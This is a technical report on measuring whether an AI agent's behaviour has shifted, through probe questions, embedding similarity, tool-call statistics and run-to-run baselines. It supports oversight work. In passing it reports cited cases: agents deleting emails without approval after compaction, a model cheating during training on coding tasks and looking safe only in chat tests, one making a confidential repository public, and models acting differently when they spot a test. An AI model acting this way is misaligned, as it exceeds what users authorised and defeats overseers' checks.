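# Measuring whether an AI agent's behaviour has changed: probe questions, embedding similarity and tool-use statistics

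## What counts as a change in an agent's behaviour

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a request, calls a tool such as a web search or a file editor, reads the result, and continues until it has an answer or has finished the job. Examples include coding assistants and systems that process refunds or tidy an inbox. In this report, "agent" means the model together with its prompt, its memory and the software around it, which engineers call the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also includes both model and harness in its definition. Any of these parts can change while the others stay the same. The agent usually keeps running after such a change but behaves a little differently, and the people who rely on it may take weeks to notice.

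A trace records every tool call in one run, in order, along with the results and the final answer. A tool call has a name and arguments, which are the values the model fills in. An agent handling a complaint might call `process_refund` with the arguments `order = 4471` and `amount = 80`. The choice of tool and the choice of amount are separate, so either can change while the other stays the same. The final answer is a poor guide to both. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked but has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

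Two runs of the same agent on the same request will often produce different traces. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes this process, called sampling. In an agent, one different token early on can lead to a different tool call and a different result, after which the runs diverge. Most models have a setting called temperature that controls the randomness, and at zero the model should always take the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, reports that in practice the services companies offer for querying their models are not deterministic even at zero. Some models no longer offer the setting. Claude Opus 4.7, for example,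 ignores it, according to OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many models.

### Events that can change an agent

A state change is any event after which the agent might behave differently. Seven kinds matter in practice.

- New weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one unchanged model name, and found that its behaviour had reversed.
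- A changed serving stack, the hardware and software that run the model. In August 2025 a faulty server setting at Anthropic occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into Claude's answers to English questions.
- An edit to the prompt or the harness. One added line meant to shorten the messages of the coding agent Claude Code also hurt its coding, by the account in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.
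- A memory write. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, give the example of a stored note that the user skims novels, which leads the agent to run a "quick" rather than a "comprehensive" check before merging a product catalogue.
- Compaction, the replacement of a long history with a shorter version, usually a summary. An email agent lost the instruction to wait for approval this way in an experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*.
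- Fine-tuning, further training on a narrower set of examples. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it went on to assert that AI should enslave humanity, a case that Kaplan (2026) recounts in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*.
- Accumulated context, the text that piles up in a long session. In the 20-turn conversations that Kirgis and colleagues ran, ChatGPT-4o's referrals to outside help peaked at the fourth turn.

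The first example may involve changes other than new weights. Kirgis and colleagues could not see what OpenAI had changed behind the model name, and people who use a provider's model usually can't.

Compaction keeps an agent's history within the amount of text its model can read at once. As the history nears that limit, the harness sends all of it to the model with a fixed request for a summary, then replaces the history with the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) finds this method in the vast majority of popular agents, and quotes a warning to users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) explains that each pass drops some detail, and after enough passes the agent works from a generic version of its own past. Long inputs also lead to poor summaries. According to *Parallel Context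 Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), a model that has to compress 96,000 tokens attends badly to the whole and writes a short, inconsistent summary.

In the email experiment, Wang and colleagues asked an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it into a summary, and a scripted message then prompted the agent to continue without authorising any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary kept the user's instruction in 25 sessions, two of which ended in deletions, compared with 28 of the 75 sessions in which the instruction was lost. Compaction therefore raised the probability of unapproved deletions from roughly zero to roughly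 0.3, and checking a single session afterwards would have revealed nothing wrong about seven times in ten.

### The question in statistical form

Because each run is partly random, an agent's behaviour is best described as a probability distribution over possible traces. We write P for the distribution before the state change and Q for the distribution after it. We can't observe P or Q directly, so we use sample runs from each to decide whether they differ and to estimate by how much.

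Dabas and colleagues write a single tool call in this form:

$$\theta \sim f_A(\cdot \mid S, M, T, q)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the arguments of the call, which the agent $A$ draws from a distribution that depends on the system prompt $S$ (the operator's standing instructions), the memory $M$, the description of the tool $T$ and the user's request $q$. The notation helps sort state changes. New weights, fine-tuning and a changed serving stack alter $f_A$ itself. A memory write or a prompt edit alters only the variables to the right of the bar, as do compaction and a lengthening session if we include the conversation history among those variables.

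For plain language models, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the yes-or-no half of the task into a standard two-sample test. The tester fixes a distribution $\pi$ over prompts $x$, collects answers $y$ from both sides, and tests the null hypothesis

$$H_0:\ \pi(x)\,P(y \mid x) = \pi(x)\,Q(y \mid x)$$

for all prompts and answers, with a limit set in advance on how often the test may raise a false alarm. The role of $\pi$ is easy to overlook. A test can only find differences on the prompts it includes, so "no change" always means no change on these questions.

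No sample can map out P in full, because there are too many possible answers. For example, the Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows about $10^{1277}$ different texts of 250 tokens. Any workable method therefore reduces each answer or trace to a few features and compares those, so it cannot detect changes in anything the features leave out. Gao and colleagues point out that if the only feature is whether an answer passes a check, the measured distance can be zero even though P and Q differ.

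It is important to measure the size of a change as well as detect it, because a large enough sample will reveal almost any difference, including unimportant ones. The statistic that Gao and colleagues use also estimates the distance between two distributions. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses to which a program sends requests) that offered Meta's Llama models. The outputs of 11 endpoints had a different distribution from those of the weights Meta had released, and some were further from it than the outputs of an entirely different language model would have been.

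A behavioural shift occurs when an agent's behaviour before and after a state change differs by more than its expected variance. Expected variance is the variation between repeated runs of an unchanged agent. The baseline is the recorded behaviour used for comparison.

### The 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The best-known early study of this kind is Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions on eight tasks, from arithmetic to medical exams, at a temperature of 0.1 to keep randomness low.

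One of the tasks was a survey of 1,506 opinion questions. Between March and June, GPT-3.5's answers changed on 27% of them. Some answers would have changed even between runs of the same version, so Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice. The March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions, and the June version's on 7.0%. By comparison, 27% is clearly a shift. However, the two smaller figures come from one model on one survey at a low temperature, and an agent at ordinary settings can vary far more between runs.

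The study also included a simple agent, a program that searched Wikipedia to answer questions needing several facts. For both models, more than 80% of the agent's final answers differed between the two versions. With GPT-4, its rate of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, and part of the reason seems to be a minor formatting problem. In March, GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer but did not write it in the format the harness expected, so the harness returned an error.

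Both models are long out of date. Agents now have many more tools, memory that lasts between sessions, and sessions long enough to need compaction. Chen and colleagues studied one kind of state change, a new version of the model, by comparing two dated snapshots. Someone who runs an agent today may face several kinds of state change in one afternoon.

### Change, error and intention

A difference between P and Q does not show which is better. In the code-writing task of Chen and colleagues, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as given and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. But the June version had wrapped its code in formatting marks, and when the researchers removed them, the share rose from 52% to 70%. The code itself had improved, but any program that ran the answers unedited would still have broken.

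Accuracy can also hide change. On the medical exam, GPT-3.5 lost only 0.8 percentage points between the versions, but 27.9% of its answers changed, so new mistakes had largely cancelled out corrected ones. An agent can also be consistently wrong. The June version of GPT-4 called nearly every number composite in a test where half were prime, so its accuracy was 51%, but comparing that version with itself would have shown almost no change. Scoring can also penalise good solutions. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

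Some changes in behaviour are intended, because operators modify agents on purpose. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, and Chen and colleagues think a stronger safety layer was the likely reason. Its replies also shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, largely because it stopped explaining its refusals. OpenAI may have wanted fewer direct answers but not shorter replies. The measurements cannot show which changes were intended, so whoever modifies an agent needs to write down beforehand what should change and what should stay the same.

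### Answers to probes and records of tool use

Asking the agent whether it has changed is no use because, as Kaplan observes, the model's description of itself comes from the same parameters that may have changed. The evidence has to come from observing what the agent does, and it has two main sources.

One method is to use probes, which are fixed questions or small tasks given to the agent only to observe how it responds. Because the probes stay the same, a difference in the answers cannot come from a difference in the work. Probes can also test situations that have not come up yet. An agent that has lost the instruction to wait for approval may work for hours before it has reason to delete something, but a direct question could reveal the loss immediately. Beyond the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues tested for this by adding a two-option question after the compacted history and checking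 whether the model picked the option that respected the user's instruction.

The other is the record of tool use in the agent's traces. The simplest way to summarise it is the tool-call distribution, which is the share of calls that goes to each tool, for example 70% reading, 25% listing and 5% deleting. This shows what the agent does on real work, which its answers to questions can misrepresent. Kaplan describes a case from MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model had learned to cheat during its training on coding tasks. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, which no set of chat questions would have caught. However, tool shares can change even when the agent has not, because they depend on the workload. A week of bug reports instead of new features will shift them. They also don't measure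 tone, opinions or refusals.

Both miss some shifts. In tests by Dabas and colleagues, every run made the same tool call and only the arguments changed, so a count of tool calls would have been identical. Irrelevant personal memories shifted between 38% and 83% of the critical arguments towards worse values, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The scenarios were deliberately worst-case, so these rates don't indicate how often this happens in ordinary use. But the effect also occurred in a trial with a real tool, where the agent set a confidential code repository to public instead of private.

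Tools are easy to count, but free-text answers are not, because two answers can share hardly a word and mean the same. The usual remedy is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model whose training places texts of similar meaning close together. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Suppose for illustration that they had two, and that an agent gave these three answers when asked what it would do with some old emails:

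| Answer | Embedding |
|---|---|
| "I'll wait for your approval." | a = (3, 4) |
| "Nothing goes until you confirm." | b = (4, 3) |
| "I've deleted them all." | c = (4, −3) |

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two such lists point in the same direction. One multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the two lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert} = \frac{3\times4 + 4\times3}{5\times5} = \frac{24}{25} = 0.96$$

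For a and c the sum is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0. Similarity ranges from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). The length of a list has no effect, so (6, 8) would score the same as (3, 4).

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an index that combines this measure with statistics on which tools an agent calls, in what order and with what arguments. Its results come from simulations, so they illustrate a design but are not evidence about how real agents drift. A similarity score also means little without a baseline from the unchanged agent. A score of 0.96 may indicate a shift if two answers from the unchanged agent typically score 0.999 against each other, but not if they typically score 0.97.

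## How much an unchanged agent varies from run to run

Suppose an agent checks the calendar before booking a meeting in seven runs out of ten. An operator edits the agent's prompt and runs it once, and the agent books without checking. The unchanged agent would have done the same in three runs out of ten, so this one trial is almost no evidence that the edit did anything. The operator has to measure how much the unchanged agent varies from run to run before comparing it with a later version.

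An unchanged agent can vary a lot from run to run. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports repeated runs of many agent configurations on four tasks. Differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and the remaining 53.9% was between runs of the same configuration. In 42% of configuration-task pairs, the agent finished in some runs but not in others.

### Repeating identical work

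The operator gives the agent the same task many times, each time from a fresh start, and keeps every trace. *Firefly* (2026) points out that a weather or stock-price tool returns different results for the same call on different days. An agent that responds to a new price has not changed, so it is best to do the whole set of runs once with simulated tools and again with live ones. The simulated tools always return the same result for the same call, so any variation must come from the model and the machines that run it. Live tools add variation from the outside world, and its size is roughly the difference in variation between the two sets.

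Simulated tools need a rule for calls that nobody foresaw. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, warns that a fixed list of responses is not enough if the agent asks different questions. The simulator in *Firefly* returns the stored result when a call is identical to a recorded one, has a language model write a result when the call differs only slightly, and returns an error when it has nothing similar. Model-written results are risky for a baseline because they can vary too. Tools that modify things also need a reset between runs. If the agent deletes an email in one run, the email must be back in the inbox before the next run starts.

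One can then compare the sequence of tools, the arguments of each call, and the text of the final answer across the traces.

### Two measures of agreement

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, defines a measure for each of the first two levels. Tool Sequence Similarity (TSS) uses the edit distance between two lists of tool names, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer list puts the distance between 0 and 1. For $N$ runs of one task, where $s_j$ is the list of tools in run $j$, TSS is one minus this distance, averaged over all pairs of runs:

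$$\mathrm{TSS}=\frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{j<j'}\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{EditDist}(s_j,s_{j'})}{\max(|s_j|,|s_{j'}|)}\right)$$

One of Yagubyan's tasks is to find an email from Acme Corp, look up Dave and schedule a meeting with him. Suppose three runs went like this:

| Run | Tools called, in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | `search_emails`, `get_contact`, `create_calendar_event` |
| 2 | `search_emails`, `get_contact`, `create_calendar_event` |
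| 3 | `search_emails`, `list_calendar_events`, `get_contact`, `create_calendar_event` |

Runs 1 and 2 are identical, so they score 1 against each other. Run 3 has one extra call, so it scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 against each of the others. The average of the three pairs is (1 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3 = 0.83.

Argument Consistency (AC) compares calls step by step. If $f_{ij}$ is the set of key-value pairs, such as `date = 2026-03-04`, in step $i$ of run $j$, the score for one step is the number of pairs that two runs share divided by the number of distinct pairs in either:

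$$\mathrm{AC}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{(j,j',i)\in\mathcal{S}}\frac{|f_{ij}\cap f_{ij'}|}{|f_{ij}\cup f_{ij'}|}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ contains every combination of two runs and a step that both reached. Suppose runs 1 and 2 book the meeting with the same date, time and duration, but one uses the title "Meeting with Dave" and the other "Acme call". The runs share three of the five distinct pairs, so the step scores 0.6. One differing value out of four lowers the score by 0.4 because both titles count in the denominator.

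AC also falls when only the sequence differs. In run 3, the extra call moves every later call one step down, so the formula compares `get_contact` with `list_calendar_events`, and `create_calendar_event` with `get_contact`. Both steps score 0. Even if every shared tool received identical arguments, runs 1 and 3 would have an AC of only 1/3, compared with a TSS of 0.75. Yagubyan lists this as a limitation. Matching calls by tool name before comparing their arguments would avoid most of this problem.

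### What repeated runs have found

Yagubyan ran six models on 19 office tasks, ten times per task, for a total of 1,140 traces. The ten tools were simulated and deterministic, and the temperature was 1.0, the default for most providers.

| Model | TSS | AC | Distinct tool sequences in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
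| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

Mean TSS was 0.87 and mean AC was 0.69, so the agents chose tools more consistently than they chose the arguments to pass to those tools, although the step alignment exaggerates the gap. The final texts matched exactly in fewer than 5% of comparisons. AC was 0.52 for vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", compared with 0.72 for clearer tasks. Task clarity affected AC more than the choice of model did.

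When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan suggests monitoring only those steps, but this may not work for longer tasks. The easy tasks averaged 1.9 calls and the hard ones 3.0, so the first two steps made up most of a typical run.

Consistent agents were also correct more often. Where TSS was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where it was lower. The scoring partly explains this link, because a run that skipped a required tool was marked incorrect and also lowered TSS. AC had no significant relation to correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign. That may hold for random variation in these tasks, where "Alice" and "alice" find the same contact. But ignoring arguments could hide the effect of a state change, because in the memory experiments of Dabas and colleagues only the arguments changed.

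*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested a simpler agent with only three actions: search, retrieve a document, and finish. Three models each answered 100 hard questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The ten runs on a question produced an average of 2.0 distinct action sequences with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 with GPT-4o and 4.2 with Llama 3.1 70B. Accuracy was 80% to 92%, depending on the model, on questions with at most two sequences, and 25% to 60% on questions with six or more. The figures for six or more sequences come from only nine questions for Claude and ten for GPT-4o. Llama's runs diverged on 86 questions, and on 59 of those they first diverged at the second step, usually the first search query.

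The newest of the eight models in these two studies, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released up to May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per task. They measured agreement in the order of actions with the same edit-distance formula as TSS. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes their results, gives scores between 0.58 and 0.78 for order, and between 0.77 and 0.90 for the mix of actions regardless of order. The tasks differ from Yagubyan's, so the scores do not show that agents have become less consistent, but they give no reason to expect newer models to be steady. Rabanser and colleagues found little improvement in consistency over 24 months of releases, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Agents also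 varied less in a simulated customer-service setting than on questions that required the live web, though the two sets of tasks differ in other ways.

An agent's average score over many tasks can stay steady from run to run while its scores on single tasks vary widely. In three full runs of *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), the overall success rate had a standard deviation of only 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679, even though the software started in an identical state each time. A baseline therefore needs figures for each task as well as the average.

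An agent can also be consistent at one level and vary at another. Khatchadourian ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 data problems. It reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of the cases but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%. In one case it decided in every run to quarantine a record with a negative price, but in only one run did it also call the tool that escalates the problem to a human. The open model GPT-OSS 20B showed the reverse pattern in three compliance cases, repeating its tool sequence exactly but changing its decision.

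Percentages like these depend on the number of runs. If an agent gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, three runs all agree 73% of the time and eight runs only 43% of the time, by Khatchadourian's calculation. Mehta's count of distinct sequences also grows with more runs. TSS does not have this problem, because it averages over pairs. Any two runs of this agent agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, however many runs there are.

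### Sampling and arithmetic

Most of the variation at ordinary settings comes from sampling. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and looked for the first token at which two runs differed. For DeepSWE-preview, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature therefore delayed the divergence but did not prevent it.

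In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Runs can differ at temperature 0 because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model's server processes requests from many users in a batch, and its low-level routines may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks first. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds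 that the calculation may be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users can't choose which batch their request joins. Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison (2025), says varying server load is the main reason nearly all hosted models are nondeterministic.

Operators who host their own model can remove this source of variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes routines whose results do not depend on the batch, with an average slowdown of about 34%. The same software accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so runs can repeat exactly even above temperature 0. A baseline still needs many seeds, since one seed produces only one of the paths the agent might take.

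Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured both effects on single answers. Two models answered each prompt 20 or 30 times, and Nicholson divided the number of distinct texts by the number of runs:

| Model | Temperature 0, same prompt | Temperature 0, reworded prompt | Temperature 0.7, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, through OpenAI's service | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
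| Llama 3.1 8B, run locally | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

A value of 0.24 means about seven different texts in 30 runs. The local model processed one request at a time, so something other than batching must explain the remaining variation. At 0.7 nearly every answer was new, so exact text matching is useless as a test for change at that setting. However, these figures count any difference in wording, and many of the answers may have meant the same thing.

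Setting the temperature to 0 only for the measurement can be misleading. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at 0 with the same harness, so a baseline recorded at 0 would have described a noticeably worse agent than the one in use. The standard deviation between complete test runs also stayed the same or rose at the lower temperature across the configurations. Mehta reports that temperature 0 cut Llama's distinct sequences from 4.2 to 2.2, but the lower figure comes from 20 questions and the higher one appears to come from all 100, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

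### Wording, servers and the mix of tasks

Nicholson's reworded prompts more than doubled the number of distinct answers at temperature 0. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, studied wording and order on a much larger scale, with over 2 million responses to personality questionnaires. Models rated statements about themselves from 1 to 5, mostly at temperature 0, with the questions in 250 different orders. Each question followed the earlier ones in the same conversation, so a new order changed what the model had already read. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points. Paraphrasing the questions added more variation in the largest models, and letting the model reason before answering also added variation in most cases.

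Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that self-ratings may not match what a model does, but their result still matters for any before-and-after comparison. If wording or order differs between the two rounds, the effect will look like a behavioural shift. The operator can avoid this by keeping both fixed.

The server is harder to control. A provider spreads requests over many machines, and a fault such as the one that put Thai characters into Claude's answers can affect only some requests. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also lists rate limits, timeouts, retries and the versions of tool servers as causes of variation. Twenty runs within ten minutes may take place under similar conditions and make the agent look steadier than it is. Spreading the runs over several days and times of day gives a more realistic estimate of how much it varies.

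Finally, the tasks themselves differ. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats each result as the outcome of two draws: first a task, then a run of the agent on that task. For an average score over $n$ tasks with $k$ runs each, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y})=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance between runs of the same task. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of all tasks and 50% of the time on the rest. Then $\sigma_b^2$ = 0.04 and $\sigma_w^2$ = 0.17. With 20 tasks and five runs of each, the standard deviation of the average is about 6 percentage points if every round draws new tasks, but about 4 if it reuses the same ones, because the first term drops out. Extra runs shrink only the second term, so they can't make up for a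 changing mix of tasks.

### What a baseline must record

A baseline for an agent that schedules meetings might contain the following entries (the figures are invented):

| Part | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Model version, full system prompt, memory contents, tool definitions, harness version, temperature 1.0 |
| Tasks | 20 tasks with exact wording, order and starting calendar |
| Sessions | 30 runs per task with simulated tools and 30 with live tools, over five days; 14 runs failed to finish |
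| Variation in tool sequence | TSS 0.91 simulated, 0.84 live, with a figure for each task |
| Variation in arguments | AC 0.74 simulated, 0.66 live, with a figure for each task |
| Variation in final text | 3% exact matches; all texts kept for comparison by meaning |

The recorded configuration should include the settings the harness actually sent, which may differ from those it logged. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the logs for Claude models showed a temperature of 0, but the requests omitted the setting, so the models ran at the provider's default. The record should also include the program that reads the agent's answers. In the same experiments, this program filled in a default decision whenever it could not find a valid one, and the logs did not mark these cases. Some of the apparent agreement between runs may therefore have been repeated failures to read the answer.

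There is no single right number of sessions. Yagubyan found that ten runs per task gave only moderately stable scores, with TSS computed on one half of the runs correlating at 0.66 with TSS computed on the other half, and recommends at least 30. The record should also keep runs that failed or needed a retry. Princeton says its scores for the mix and order of actions compare only successful runs, which suits a comparison of models, but an operator who did the same could miss a new way of failing. If real sessions are long enough to trigger compaction, some baseline sessions should be too. Bjarnason and colleagues left compaction out of their study, so their figures may not apply to agents that use it.

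To measure run-to-run variation, the operator should keep complete traces, including arguments and tool results, as well as the scores. The operator can't tell later from a TSS of 0.91 which tool an agent has stopped using. The operator can also use the traces to run a null test of the probes and to set the threshold above which a difference counts as a shift.

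## Choosing probe questions and asking them without disturbing the agent

Repeated runs of ordinary tasks show how much an agent varies, but they miss behaviour that the tasks never call for. An inbox agent that has lost the instruction to wait for approval shows no sign of it until it has a reason to delete something, and a probe can supply that reason. The operator has to choose questions that would reveal the change and ask them without altering the working agent.

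### What the questions should reveal

Most useful probes concern one of four subjects. These examples are for an agent that tidies an inbox:

| Subject | Example probe |
|---|---|
| Conduct under a rule | "The list of suggested deletions is ready. What do you do next?" |
| Stated preference | "Would you rather archive old newsletters or delete them?" |
| Working method | "Two contacts are called Dave. Which tool do you call first?" |
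| Identity | "What is your role here, and what is your current goal?" |

The rule question doesn't state the rule, because asking "May you delete emails without approval?" would remind the agent of the instruction it may have lost.

Identity questions are a popular choice. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, propose asking an agent at several check-ins to describe who it is and what its current plan is. Leaving aside a tiny term that prevents division by zero, their persistence score comes to

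$$\mathcal{P}=1-\frac{\bar{d}}{d_{\max}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between consecutive descriptions, computed for example from their embeddings, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance between any two descriptions. Because the formula divides by $d_{\max}$, it can't separate trivial rewording from a real change. If three descriptions all lie 0.01 apart, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0, and the same is true if they all lie 0.5 apart. An operator is better off keeping the raw distances and comparing them with a baseline.

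Perrier and Bennett also suggest a simpler test of continuity, which is to tell the agent at step 1 that its assigned ID is 2934 and ask for the ID at step 4. Questions like this have a right answer, so they are useful after compaction, when the operator wants to know which facts the summary kept.

Some evidence suggests that identity questions are the least sensitive of the four. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of long coding sessions on a model's answers, using a scale from 0 to 3. For six models that changed noticeably, answers to questions such as "Who are you?" changed by an average of 0.09 points. The change was 0.61 for questions about the model's own coding, such as its favourite programming language, and 0.63 for questions about its relation to the user, such as "Are we friends?" An agent may still name itself correctly long after its other answers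 have changed.

It is best to score each subject separately. In a preliminary trial by Kaplan, the overall score across seven subjects did not change, although two of them clearly shifted.

### Writing questions whose answers can move

Kaplan checked every question against written criteria before using it. Reasonable reviewers should agree on which answer is good. If the answer depends on who is in charge, the system prompt has to establish that, because a user's claim to be in charge isn't proof. In a plain chat, where the model can't take actions such as sending an email, the question should be what the model would do. An agent with simulated tools can take the action, which is better evidence.

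Each question needs several wordings, because an agent may respond to an odd phrase rather than to the question. Kaplan had a separate model write six wordings of each question and then reviewed them all. Comparing the answers shows whether they depend on phrasing. Perrier and Bennett measure this as the share of pairs of wordings that receive equivalent answers. The answers to six wordings are not six independent pieces of evidence, since the wordings are all versions of the same question.

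Scores on the probe questions also need room to rise and fall. In one of Kaplan's comparisons, 97% of the reference model's answers already had the top mark of 7, so the scale could barely measure any improvement. Ding and colleagues had the same problem when testing whether models still followed formatting instructions after long sessions. All 900 answers passed their first test, which made it useless. They then wrote nine harder tasks, tried them out, and kept the four that the model passed between 30% and 90% of the time.

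A few questions about important rules should stay in the set even if the unchanged agent always answers them well, because even a single wrong answer to one of them matters. The operator can add borderline versions to catch smaller changes. For the inbox agent, a borderline question might ask what it does with obvious spam after the user says to "clean this up a bit".

Requests that fix the exact output leave no room at all. Ding and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 four formatting requests, each after a real coding session and again after meaningless filler of the same length. They then divided the length of the answer after the session by the length after the filler:

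| Request | Length ratio |
|---|---|
| Answer in one word | 1.0 |
| Give one shell command with no introduction | 13.8 |
| Answer in one sentence | 0.8 |
| Return one exact piece of JSON (a structured data format) | 1.0 |

Only the answers to the request for a shell command changed greatly in length. The one-sentence answers stayed about the same length but drifted towards the topic of the session, which a length count would not detect. Tests like these need no human or AI judge, so they are easy to repeat.

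A good set also includes questions whose answers should never change. Ding and colleagues asked 22 models questions such as "What is 7 times 8?", and 21 of them scored the same after a real session as after filler. The scores for the other model, DeepSeek V3, differed by 0.20 because the provider had returned an empty reply. If the answer to such a question appears to change, the operator should check for a measurement fault before looking for a change in the agent.

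A model that recognises a probe as a test may behave differently. Two AI judges rated how likely Kaplan's questions were to come from a test, and gave them about 6 out of 7. Kaplan found that answers to the most test-like questions shifted no more than answers to the others, but this finding covers only 30 questions on one subject. Phrasing a probe as a natural next request in the agent's work is a sensible precaution.

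### Asking on a copy

Any question asked in a live session becomes part of the history the model reads at every later step, so it can change the agent's later work and its answers to later probes.

Ding and colleagues measured the size of this effect while testing whether a short reminder would restore a model's usual tone after a long session. On ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the average score was 1.54 out of 3 with no reminder and 2.91 with one. They also tried inserting exchanges in the same format on irrelevant topics. Four short messages about unit conversions raised the score to 2.00, and four about headings for notes raised it to 1.90. An unrelated question in the live session can therefore undo part of the shift that the operator is trying to measure.

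Their remedy is to copy the session, ask on the copy and throw the copy away. For an agent that uses tools, the full procedure is:

1. Pause the agent between steps and save its state: the system prompt, the conversation with all tool calls and results, the memory, and the files it is working on.
2. Make a fresh copy for each probe, so that no question follows another.
3. Connect the copy to simulated tools, or to a separate copy of the files and memory.
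4. Add the probe as the next user message, and record the answer and any tool calls.
5. Delete the copy and let the original continue.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Anthropic's *Work with sessions* says that a saved session in its agent software contains the prompt, tool calls, results and responses, but not the files. A "fork" copies that history into a new session and leaves the original's history unchanged. But Anthropic warns that if the forked agent edits a file, the edit is real and any other session working in the same directory will see it. The same applies to anything else the two copies share, such as a mailbox or a long-term memory. If a probe asks the inbox agent what it does next, the agent could delete real emails.

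### Holding everything else fixed

The operator runs the procedure once before the state change and once after it. Everything else should stay the same, including the wording, system prompt, temperature, answer length limit, tools and scoring method. The reasoning setting, which controls whether the model writes out its thinking before it answers, should also stay the same because the same model can answer very differently with it on and off.

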